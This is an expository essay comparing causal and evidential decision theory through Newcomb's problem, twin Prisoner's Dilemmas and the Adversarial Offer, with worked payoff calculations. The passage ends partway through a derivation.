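# Whether causal decision theory fails in games where other agents can predict an agent's decision procedure

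## What is causal decision theory, and what changes when someone can predict the choice?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed their beliefs about anything the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), on which a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, using probabilities conditional on the act. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday decisions. Their recommendations differ when another agent has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. Critics of CDT have devised games with such predictions in which, they argue, agents who follow CDT do worse than a rational agent should.

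### Acts, states and the two formulas

In decision theory, acts are the options open to the agent, and states are the ways the world might be, in the respects that matter to the agent. Each act combined with each state yields an outcome. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. In the money games below, the agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so dollars can serve as utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability.

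The dispute is over which probability to use, and a student's bad argument for not studying shows why this matters. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that he may as well have fun whether he is going to pass or fail, since not studying is better in either case. His mistake is to treat whether he passes as independent of whether he studies. Suppose he assigns utility 1 to passing after studying, 5 to passing without studying, −8 to failing after studying and −2 to failing without studying. If he thinks his chance of passing is 90% with studying and 20% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

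So the states in the table have to be independent of the acts. According to the textbook, the split between CDT and EDT comes from two readings of "independent". Requiring that the act not causally affect the states gives CDT, while requiring that the act give no evidence about them gives EDT.

To put this exactly, let K stand for a full description of the things the agent cannot influence, including how the outcomes he cares about depend on what he does. David Lewis, one of the theory's founders, called such a description a dependency hypothesis. For the student, one K is that he would pass either way, another that he would pass only if he studied, a third that he would fail either way. (Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in these reproduce the figures above.) Lewis's 1981 formula for CDT, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives it, weighs each outcome by the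 plain credence in K:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

The sum runs over every K, and u(A & K) is the utility of doing A when K holds. EDT puts a conditional credence in the same place:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A & K)

P(K | A) is the agent's credence in K on the supposition that he does A. Philosophers have proposed several other versions of CDT, some of which replace the sum over K with the probability of "if I did A, then S would happen". In ordinary cases, all these versions rank acts the same way.

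The two formulas differ only in whether they weight each K by P(K | A) or by P(K). If learning that he will do A would not change the agent's credence in any K, the weights are equal and so are the sums. This is usually the case, and it holds for the student as long as deciding to study tells him nothing about which of the three kinds of student he is. But if he thinks that most people who study would have passed anyway, studying gets a higher V because it is evidence that he is one of those people, and that evidence does not affect U.

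One event is often evidence for another without influencing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that gives some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. Robert Stalnaker first proposed a causal measure of expected utility in a 1972 letter to Lewis, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He wrote that "only an ostrich" would count evidence of this kind as a reason to act, since the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that he was not changing the facts. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic statement, held that preferring an act and preferring the news of it come to the same thing, "for you make the news" (quoted in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). EDT is also simpler than CDT, because its formula needs only the agent's probabilities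 and utilities and no account of what causes what.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the formulas disagree, and it was first published in Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. He may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast his choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she forecast that he would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that he would take both. He knows all this except which forecast she made.

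| | She forecast one box | She forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| He takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| He takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she is 90% accurate, meaning that whichever choice he makes, there is a 0.9 probability that she predicted it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the following EDT calculation.

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

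V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. For CDT, the relevant K is whether the million is already there, and q is the agent's credence that it is.

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, but q depends on what the agent expects himself to do. If he is evenly torn, q is 0.5, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If he is almost certain he will take both, q is close to 0.1, and the acts are worth about $100,000 and $101,000. In other games with a predictor, which act ranks higher can change as the agent's expectation about his own choice changes. This is called decision instability, and in those games the argument has to take q into account.

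EDT and causal decision theory disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than 90%. With accuracy R, EDT favours one box when R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, or R > 0.5005. At exactly 50.05%, the two acts tie at an expected $500,500 each. At 51%, the expected value is $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for both. The threshold is close to 50% because the million is a thousand times the visible prize; if it were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 55%. Nozick supposed that everybody would take both boxes at 60%. Neal, who defends taking both, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave. On these figures, a one-boxer has no reason to switch at 60%, since the expected value is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both.

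Accuracy here means the chance of a correct forecast given the choice made. A predictor can have a good overall record without being accurate in this sense. Suppose 95 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts "both" every time. She is right 95% of the time but has no predictive skill. The opaque box is always empty, so taking only that box is no evidence that it contains money, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

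The agent must also lack any private information that reveals the forecast. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice then adds no evidence about the box's contents, so EDT gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

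The argument for taking both boxes relies on causal dominance and does not need the formula for U. Causal dominance is the principle that an act is better if it yields more in every state, provided the agent cannot influence which state holds. The agent here cannot influence whether the million is in the opaque box. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The student who argued himself out of studying made the same kind of comparison, but the principle did not apply to him because he could influence which state he was in.

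*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up as rich as possible. Whatever she saw, she would tell him to take both boxes. He knows this without hearing from her, so on the two-boxer's view he already knows which act is better in light of all the facts, and EDT recommends the other one. The same reasoning applies if the predictor is 100% accurate. Some philosophers think the agent should take only one box in that case, since the choice then seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with the causal theorists: a man who takes one box and finds the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

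### What a predictor predicts

A predictor can forecast a choice without seeing the future. The forecast comes before the act and is not affected by it, so the two must match because of something earlier, which is the agent's decision procedure. This is whatever in him turns a situation into a choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws it as a common cause. The agent's predisposition to take one box or two influences both his act and, because the predictor has studied him, her forecast. In the paper's diagrams, CDT evaluates an act by cutting the link between predisposition and act, as if someone had set the choice from outside, so the act gives no information about the forecast. EDT keeps the link and treats the act as evidence about the forecast.

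A predictor might learn about an agent's decision procedure in several ways. In the textbook's version, she scans the agent's brain the night before and reads off how he is disposed to choose. She could instead learn from his past choices or those of people like him. Neal's more realistic predictors sort participants into categories and use the record of how each category has chosen. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that most people playing rock-paper-scissors fall into patterns an opponent can exploit. If the agent is a deterministic computer program and the predictor has its source code, she can work out exactly what it will do.

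A predictor can also run a copy of the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an atom-by-atom duplicate of a physical agent as a possibility in principle, and copying software is routine. Copies can matter even when nobody is predicting anything. Suppose two partners in crime face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 8 years. If they think so much alike that each is 80% confident the other will choose as he does, confessing carries an expected sentence of 4 years (0.8 × 5) and silence 2.4 years (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8), so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing, because neither partner's choice affects the other's and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, the agent chooses as if he were setting the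 output of his decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in his partner's head.

If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, it can be unclear whether the boxes are filled before the choice, as the two-boxer assumes. Neal argues that if the simulation is good enough to be conscious, the agent cannot tell whether he is the original or the simulation, and if he is the simulation, his choice helps cause what goes into the box. In that case, on Neal's analysis, CDT recommends taking one box. In other cases, the predictor makes her forecast and fills the boxes, and the agent then has as long as he likes to think. Neal treats this time after the forecast as essential, because deliberation before the forecast might influence it, and the two theories might then not disagree.

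People disagree about how accurately anyone could predict such choices, but the games only require a predictor who is right more often than chance, and whoever sets up the game can choose prizes to suit her accuracy.

### Missing a gain, expecting a loss, losing for certain

The oldest complaint about CDT is that its followers end up with less money. With a 90% predictor, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reported the taunt in *Why Aincha Rich* as "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" *Richness and rationality*, which defends CDT, describes the complaint as the claim that CDT leads agents to decisions that foreseeably leave them less well off than agents who decide in some other way. This compares two-boxers with what other people got. A two-boxer always leaves with at least $1,000, and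 only a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudged can leave with nothing. Nobody can use the game to drain a causal decision theorist of money either, because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, one who realises the opaque box will be empty would not pay more than $1,000 to play.

It would be worse for CDT if it led an agent to accept an expected loss, by taking a deal on which buyers lose money on average when he could decline at no cost. The loss is measured against zero, not against what other people win. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their Adversarial Offer to produce such a loss. In it, a seller has put money in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Other people have a motive to set up a case like this, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor gives away a million dollars. A defender of CDT can reply that the average loss is conditional on buying, and that CDT and EDT disagree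 about whether to judge acts by conditional averages. If the outcomes are weighted by P(K) instead, the same deal can show an expected profit.

That reply is unavailable when the loss is certain. The usual example is a Dutch book, a set of deals that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together lose him money however things turn out. Showing that he ends up poorer doesn't require either kind of probability. His defender must either find fault with the set-up or deny that a sure loss over several choices shows any one of them to be irrational.

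## Does earning less than other people in these games show that the theory is wrong?

Critics of CDT have turned the taunt about riches into an argument with stated premises. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend it. For Newcomb's problem it runs roughly as follows:

1. One-boxers receive more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that they do.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better than taking both.
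4. So CDT commits whoever faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Some critics of causal decision theory (CDT) conclude that it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because everybody knows in advance that this choice, which CDT forbids, will earn more money on average.

The claim about averages is hard to dispute, since the figures of $900,000 and $101,000 follow from the rules of the game with a 90% predictor. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe points out that she might have been lucky and gone home with $1,001,000. Erica answers that over many rounds a player's average almost certainly comes close to the expected figure. The claim about foresight also holds, because anyone who knows the rules, including a two-boxer, can work this out beforehand.

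It is much less clear that these averages show which option is worse. They compare two groups of people, while an option is worse for a particular person if he could have done better by choosing differently. One could complete the argument by adding the premise that a choice is rational only if it has the highest expected return. Wells rejects this premise as question-begging in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. "Expected return" here is just another name for V, and causal theorists deny that rational agents maximise V.

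Wells thinks the critics' argument is stronger if it treats the difference in wealth as something to explain. On this version, the best explanation of why one-boxers are richer is that they choose well and two-boxers choose badly. The causal theorist then has to offer a better explanation.

### Better choices or fuller boxes?

Lewis replied that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The two-boxers' opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so they never had a choice about whether to have a million. James Joyce gave an influential version of this reply in 1999. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, he argued that the two-boxer, unlike the one-boxer, makes the best of his situation, whatever is in the box.

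Wells supports the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Every month a blue-eyed player takes only the opaque box and leaves with $1,000,000, while a green-eyed player takes both and leaves with $1,000. The blue-eyed player is far richer because of his eyes, even though he gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. On his view, that property explains their wealth in the same way.

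Wells acknowledges a difference between the two games. A player who knows the colour of his own eyes learns nothing about the box from his choice, so EDT also tells him to take both boxes in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem he doesn't know the relevant facts about his brain, and his choice is his best evidence about them.

Gallow's dialogue gives the numbers behind the causal theorist's explanation. With a 90% predictor, the average results depend on whose boxes the player is choosing from:

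| | Boxes as she fills them for one-boxers | Boxes as she fills them for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

The argument from riches compares $900,000 with $101,000, which are in different columns. Within each column, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. On average, Chloe has $101,000 in front of her and takes all of it, whereas Erica has $901,000 in front of her and leaves $1,000 behind. Chloe concludes that the rationality of a person's choices should be judged by the wealth they add, and that the wealth already in front of the person is irrelevant.

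She also imagines that the predictor paid the million straight into the player's bank account the day before, so the player only has to decide whether to pick up $1,000 from the table. Erica would leave it there. She agrees that doing so would not cause the deposit, but it would be evidence of the deposit, and she thinks that is enough to count the million in favor of her choice. So they still disagree about whether to use P(K | A) or P(K), and the facts about who ends up rich cannot settle that, because they already agree on those facts.

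Some one-boxers think the comparison with eye colour misses what is special about Newcomb's problem. According to a reply quoted in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, someone might envy another person's genes if a predictor rewarded genes, but Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, envies the one-boxer, Irene, only for her choice, whatever reasoning led to it. This is a fair point about the rules, because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing however the player arrives at it. Wells would instead say that the two-boxer wishes she were the sort of person the predictor favours, but still doesn't want to give up $1,000 now that the contents of the boxes are fixed.

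In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues against the defence that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more than a thousand. In a Frankfurt case, someone wants a person to make a certain choice and is ready to intervene if the person is about to choose otherwise, but the person makes that choice unprompted and nobody interferes. Philosophers who use these cases typically claim that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim must give up the two-boxers' defence. A causal theorist who rejects the claim can keep the defence.

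One-boxers also have to limit comparisons of wealth. Gallow's players remember an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica and Chloe each saw an empty box. Fred saw a million in his, took it, and left the $1,000. He ended up richer than Erica, yet she thinks he chose badly. She says wealth is a sign of rationality only among people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Fred had different evidence. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that the original argument still works under this rule. Two-boxers who know themselves believe that the opaque box is empty, while one-boxers who know themselves believe that it is full. If a difference in beliefs about the boxes makes a comparison unfair, the comparison in Newcomb's problem is unfair too.

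### Games in which followers of EDT earn less

The argument would be much weaker if followers of EDT could also foreseeably end up poorer. Lewis looked for a case where this happens. The obvious one has a predictor who announces that she will leave the million if and only if she predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational, whichever that is, but Lewis decided that this case was impossible.

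Let m₁ be the player's credence that the million is there if he takes one box, and m₂ his credence that it is there if he takes both. The visible $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, so EDT prefers one box when m₁ > m₂ + 0.001. But taking both boxes is then irrational by EDT's standard, so the predictor rewards it, which puts m₂ near 1 and m₁ near 0 and contradicts the inequality. If m₁ < m₂ + 0.001, taking one box is irrational and the predictor rewards that, which puts m₁ near 1 and m₂ near 0, again a contradiction. If m₁ = m₂ + 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so she never leaves the million. Both credences are then 0, which contradicts the equality.

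The predictor makes EDT recommend a choice by announcing a large reward for it. Lewis therefore conceded, with regret, that the dispute was a standoff, since each side could consistently keep its own view of whether the one-boxers' riches prove anything. *Richness and rationality* also ends its discussion of the argument in deadlock.

Lewis's proof covers a single choice, and later authors have looked at games with several stages. Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which he claimed that EDT does foreseeably worse. Ahmed and Price objected that it was subtly incoherent and that it averaged returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells then devised a game in which players who follow EDT pay $2,000 to avoid looking at a light, because they foresee that if they looked, they would make a purchase they now hope not to make, whether the light was on or off. On average, they lose $1,000 a round,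 while players who follow CDT gain $1,000. Ahmed called the comparison unfair because the two kinds of player have different beliefs about what they will do later.

Weatherson's game avoids that objection. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and the player sees it while the predictor does not. He then announces "Up" or "Down". She hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. His payoffs, in units of utility, are these:

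| Coin and announcement | She guesses heads | She guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

She wants to guess correctly. Before the game, she predicts with nearly perfect accuracy what he will announce after heads and after tails. If she expects the same announcement either way, she learns nothing from it, so she tosses her own coin to guess. She also does this if his announcement surprises her.

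After heads, everybody should say Up, because the worst result of Up is 40 and the best result of Down is 0. After tails, the value of each announcement depends on what she predicted he would say after tails:

| After tails | She predicted Up | She predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| He says Up | 34 | 40 |
| He says Down | 22 | 44 |

In the left column she guesses at random, so Up gives him the average of 40 and 28, and Down gives him the average of 0 and 44. In the right column she expects Up after heads and Down after tails, so she takes Up to mean heads, which gives him 40, and Down to mean tails, which gives him 44.

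EDT compares the two cells in which she has predicted correctly and recommends Down, since 44 is more than 34. But a player with this plan gives the coin away every time. He gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal theorists disagree about the choice after tails. On the version of CDT that Gallow defends, the player in a game of this form adds up the numbers in each row. He gets 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so he says Up. He therefore says Up however the coin lands, so she learns nothing from his answer, and his four possible payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 are equally likely, with an average of 127. Other causal theories, including Arntzenius's, recommend Down, as EDT does, so the case does not show that causal theorists in general do better.

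It does answer Ahmed's complaint about Wells's game. All players say Up after heads, and the predictor knows this. On Weatherson's account, players who have seen tails are in the same state of mind whichever theory they follow, and only their choice after tails accounts for the difference between the 42 and the 127.

An evidentialist could still object to comparing overall averages, which are 42 for EDT and 127 for Gallow's theory. Among players who have seen tails, those who follow EDT get 44 and those who follow Gallow's theory get 34. EDT players fall behind only after heads, when they get 40 and the others average 220. The evidentialist could say, as Ahmed and Price said about Arntzenius's case, that the overall averages cover the wrong population, because the relevant players are the ones who know what this player knows when he chooses. That seems a reasonable defence of EDT, but it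 gives up the simple argument that EDT is better because its followers end up richer. Comparing only people with the player's own evidence amounts to comparing V, and causal theorists never doubted that one-boxing has the higher V.

Weatherson has another reason for distrusting the appeal to riches. If the 400 in his table is replaced with x, followers of Gallow's theory average (108 + x)/4, which is more than the other group's 42 only if x is more than 60. But x matters only after heads, where followers of both theories choose Up. So which group ends up richer depends on a number that has no bearing on the one choice they disagree about. He allows that theories that do not judge a choice solely by what can still follow from it may be able to use this appeal, and FDT is one of them.

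No theory comes out ahead in every game. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) gives a recipe for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. The basic idea, as Oesterheld and Conitzer put it when citing Skalse, is that if somebody rewards people for using theory Y, people who use theory X will earn less. If a benefactor gave a million dollars to every follower of CDT, followers of EDT would be comparatively poor, but nobody would change their mind about Newcomb's problem as a result. One might answer that followers of the two theories do not face equivalent problems when the benefactor treats them differently. Skalse discusses when two problems are equivalent. This question is awkward for critics of CDT, because two-boxers say that the predictor also treats them differently from one-boxers.

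### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin

A Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin, like the one between the two partners in crime, raises the same dispute without a rich predictor handing out prizes. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes it as a trade of tokens. Each of two players holds a token worth $100 to him and $200 to the other. In separate rooms, each decides whether to give his token away. One player's winnings are as follows:

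| | Twin gives | Twin keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives | $200 | $0 |
| Player keeps | $300 | $100 |

Let p be the player's credence that his twin will give. Then

U(give) = p × $200

U(keep) = p × $300 + (1 − p) × $100 = p × $200 + $100

Keeping is $100 better for every p, so CDT recommends keeping. Both twins reason this way and get $100 each, although each would have got $200 if both had given.

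For EDT, the important number is the probability r that the twins choose alike:

V(give) = r × $200

V(keep) = r × $100 + (1 − r) × $300

Giving has the higher value when r is above 0.75. With exact copies, r is 1, and the comparison is between $200 and $100.

Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The token trade fits this description exactly, with the twin's token as the opaque box, which holds $200 or nothing, and the player's own token as the visible $100. The required accuracy is higher than in the usual Newcomb problem only because the visible prize is half the hidden one instead of a thousandth of it.

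Lewis thought it rational to keep the token (in his version, to "rat" on the other prisoner). A causal theorist says that being rational is unfortunate for both twins, but that a player who gave his token away while his twin kept hers would only make himself poorer.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reject this answer when the twins are identical deterministic programs. CDT evaluates giving by changing one program's action while holding the other's fixed. But it is logically impossible for one to give while the other keeps, so the $300 and $0 payoffs in the table can never occur. In their view, CDT accounts for causal links between the two actions but not logical ones.

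They admit that CDT gives the right advice to someone who can alter one program after the copying but before the game, which is to make it keep its token. They add that a person writing a program to play against its own copy should not make it follow CDT. A causal theorist can agree, because the programmer's decision comes before the copying and affects what both copies do, so CDT tells him to write a program that gives. The disagreement is about what the program should do once it is running, when it can affect only its own token. Here the causal theorist has to accept that an agent can be rational even though a designer following CDT would have built it differently. Lewis accepted something close to this when he said that riches can go to the irrational.

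The problem arises even when predictions are imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict that the agent will, and the payoffs are those of the token trade. The agent then expects $180 if it cooperates (0.9 × $200) and $120 if it does not (0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $300). CDT still recommends not cooperating, because the agent's action does not affect what the programmers have predicted. A causal theorist would change this advice if the programmers could see the agent's move before making theirs, or if they were going to play again, because cooperating would then affect what they do.

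Soares and Fallenstein also claim that such correlations arise readily wherever others know something about an agent's decision procedure and act on what they expect it to do. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* goes further and calls Newcomblike problems "the norm". The first claim is plausible, since friends, rivals and employers all act on their expectations of one another. But it does not follow that CDT and EDT often disagree. If the programmers were right only 60% of the time, EDT would also favour keeping the token, by $180 to $120. The correlation must also hold given everything the agent knows about himself, as the case of the philosophy student who could work out her own predictor's forecast shows. These cases make it harder to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, but they do not show how often it matters which of the two theories a person follows.

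### Why critics looked for voluntary losses

In all these games the causal theorist can say that the better result was never available to him, so critics needed a game in which it was. A case in Gallow's dialogue comes closer. Envelope Y always contains $20. A predictor who is 90% accurate has put $100 in envelope X if she predicted that the player would take Y, and nothing if she predicted X. On the theory Chloe ends up defending, the player should take X. If he does, he expects to get $10, which is $10 less than Y would have given him. If he took Y, he would expect X to hold $90 and would be passing up $70. Erica takes Y, gets $20 and asks why Chloe isn't rich. Chloe can still reply that Erica's envelopes held more money. But Chloe could also have taken $20, whatever the predictor had done. This makes her choice harder to defend than two-boxing, although it never leaves her with less than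 she brought.

A player can also hand over money without making a voluntary loss in the relevant sense. In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail case, a researcher releases a computer virus only if he is confident that a trading program will pay him $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million. Once the virus is out, refusing costs at least $50 million more than paying, so CDT recommends paying, which is why he releases it. EDT also recommends paying, since by then the program already knows about the virus.

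In their Evidential Blackmail, refusing has no cost, and EDT is the theory that recommends paying. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the program perfectly, asks it for $100 million. He sends this demand only if there is no scandal and he predicts payment, or there is a scandal and he predicts refusal. Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends losing $100 million rather than $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. On average, a program that would pay loses $100.2 million, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

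To make an equally damaging case against CDT, critics needed a losing deal that its followers would accept even though they could decline for free. The reply that other people had better opportunities would be much weaker there, because the buyer could have kept his money whatever the seller had predicted. Skalse's recipe would not produce such a case either. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, rewarding people for using some other theory leaves a causal decision theorist with less than they get, but gives him no reason to pay for anything.

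They also had a practical reason. Someone who thinks CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem might still use it because he will probably never meet the predictor and so loses almost nothing. He would have more reason to worry about a losing deal that other people had a motive to offer him.

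## How can a predictor sell a causal decision theorist a losing bet?

Oesterheld and Conitzer built a losing deal of this kind out of two closed boxes. A seller offers them at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in every box she predicted he would not buy. If she predicted he would buy box 1, only box 2 contains money. If she predicted he would buy nothing, both boxes do. She keeps whatever is in a box he leaves behind. Her accuracy is 0.75, and the buyer knows this along with all the other rules. He has no coin or other randomising device whose outcome she cannot predict. This is the Adversarial Offer, and the buyer's profit or loss is as follows:

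| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 0.75 probability that she predicted it and left that box empty. Otherwise she made a mistake, and it doesn't matter which one, because either mistake puts $3 in the box he bought. So on each sale she expects to make

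$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

and he loses 25 cents on average, although he could have kept his dollar. EDT works with the same conditional probability and recommends buying nothing. As Oesterheld and Conitzer read them, so do the other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Why CDT recommends a purchase

The buyer cannot influence what the seller did yesterday, so CDT has him weigh the contents of the boxes by P(K), his credences as they stand. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted box 1, box 2 and nothing. One of the three must be true, so

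p₁ + p₂ + p₀ = 1

Box 1 contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so his credence that it contains money is p₂ + p₀. For box 2 it is p₁ + p₀. Adding these gives

(p₂ + p₀) + (p₁ + p₀) = 1 + p₀

Since p₀ cannot be negative, the total is at least 1. Two numbers below ½ cannot add up to 1, so he must think that at least one of the boxes has a probability of ½ or more of containing money. After subtracting the price, CDT gives that box a value of

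U ≥ ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Buying nothing is worth $0, so CDT recommends a purchase whatever his credences are.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller predicted he would take box 1, a 30% chance that she predicted box 2 and a 20% chance that she predicted he would buy neither. He then thinks box 1 has a 50% chance of containing money and box 2 has a 70% chance, so buying box 1 is worth $0.50 to him and buying box 2 is worth $1.10. He buys box 2. Buying the better box is always worth at least $0.50 to him, and it is worth exactly that only if he thinks there is a 50% chance that she predicted each box.

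The proof's only assumptions about the buyer are that his credences obey the laws of probability and that he chooses the act with the highest U. It holds even if he understands the rules and does not underrate the seller.

The proof doesn't rely on causal dominance, since buying box 1 pays more than declining in two columns of the table but less in the other. At least one box always contains money, so a friend who had seen inside them would always tell the buyer to buy a box, but not always the same one. The buyer knows beforehand that some purchase would be profitable, but he doesn't know which, and choosing a box is evidence that it is the wrong one.

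Once he has paid, he has that evidence and thinks his box has only a 25% chance of containing $3. That makes it worth 75 cents, so he agrees with the seller that the seller got the better deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he can foresee this regret, which is a symptom of decision instability.

The seller can profit without knowing more than the buyer about what is in the boxes. In a variant by Oesterheld and Conitzer, an outside predictor fills the boxes and hands them to the seller, who never looks inside. She and the buyer then have the same information about the contents, and she still expects to make 25 cents.

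### How accurate does the seller have to be?

Let c be the price of a box, x the prize, and q (from here on) the seller's accuracy. She wants a prize that satisfies two conditions. The buyer must be willing to buy whatever his credences are, which requires x/2 > c. She must also make money on average, which requires (1 − q) × x < c. Together these give

2c < x < c/(1 − q)

Some prize lies between these limits whenever 1/(1 − q) is greater than 2, or equivalently when q is greater than ½. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the same range for a $1 price and a seller with accuracy ½ + ε, with the prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). A buyer who follows CDT always buys one of the two boxes, so the seller only has to predict which one more accurately than she would by guessing.

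| Accuracy | Prizes that work at a $1 price | Buyer's average loss if the prize is $2.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | 1 cent |
| 60% | $2.00 to $2.50 | 19 cents |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | 50 cents |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | 80 cents |

If the seller's predictions are 51% accurate, she has to set the prize precisely. With a prize of $2.02, CDT values the better box at one cent or more after the price (½ × $2.02 − $1), while the buyer's average loss is $1 − 0.49 × $2.02, or about one cent. At $1.99, a buyer who thought each box equally likely to hold the prize, and was sure that she had not predicted a refusal, would keep his dollar. She would lose just under half a cent per sale if she raised the prize to $2.05.

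Her edge is so small that even after 10,000 independent sales, she would have roughly a one in six chance of being behind. Her expected profit over those sales is $102, with a standard deviation of about $101.

Further down the table, the gap between the buyer's expectation and his average result is much larger. According to CDT, the better box in every row is worth at least a cent more than it costs. Against a seller who is 90% accurate, he loses an average of 80 cents per dollar spent. The $3 prize in the original case is more than the seller needs to offer, and at 75% accuracy she would make nearly twice as much per sale by offering $2.02.

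The losses can also be large, at least for a buyer who values every dollar equally. Suppose the prize is $1,000,000 and the seller is 90% accurate. The same two conditions then allow any price between $100,000 and $500,000. A buyer who paid $450,000 would get a box that contains $100,000 on average.

A prize above the lower limit of 2c guarantees a sale to every follower of CDT, but a seller who knew what probabilities her customer assigned to the boxes could offer a smaller prize. The buyer who gave box 2 a 70% chance of containing money would pay $1 for it if the prize were more than about $1.43.

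She needs even less accuracy if there are more boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer use two, but the arithmetic extends to n boxes of which the buyer may take at most one. (This extension is a calculation from the rules and not a result from their paper.) His credence that a given box contains money is 1 minus his credence that she predicted he would buy it. Over all n boxes, these credences add up to at least n − 1, so at least one of them is (n − 1)/n or more. The prize then has to satisfy

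c × n/(n − 1) < x < c/(1 − q)

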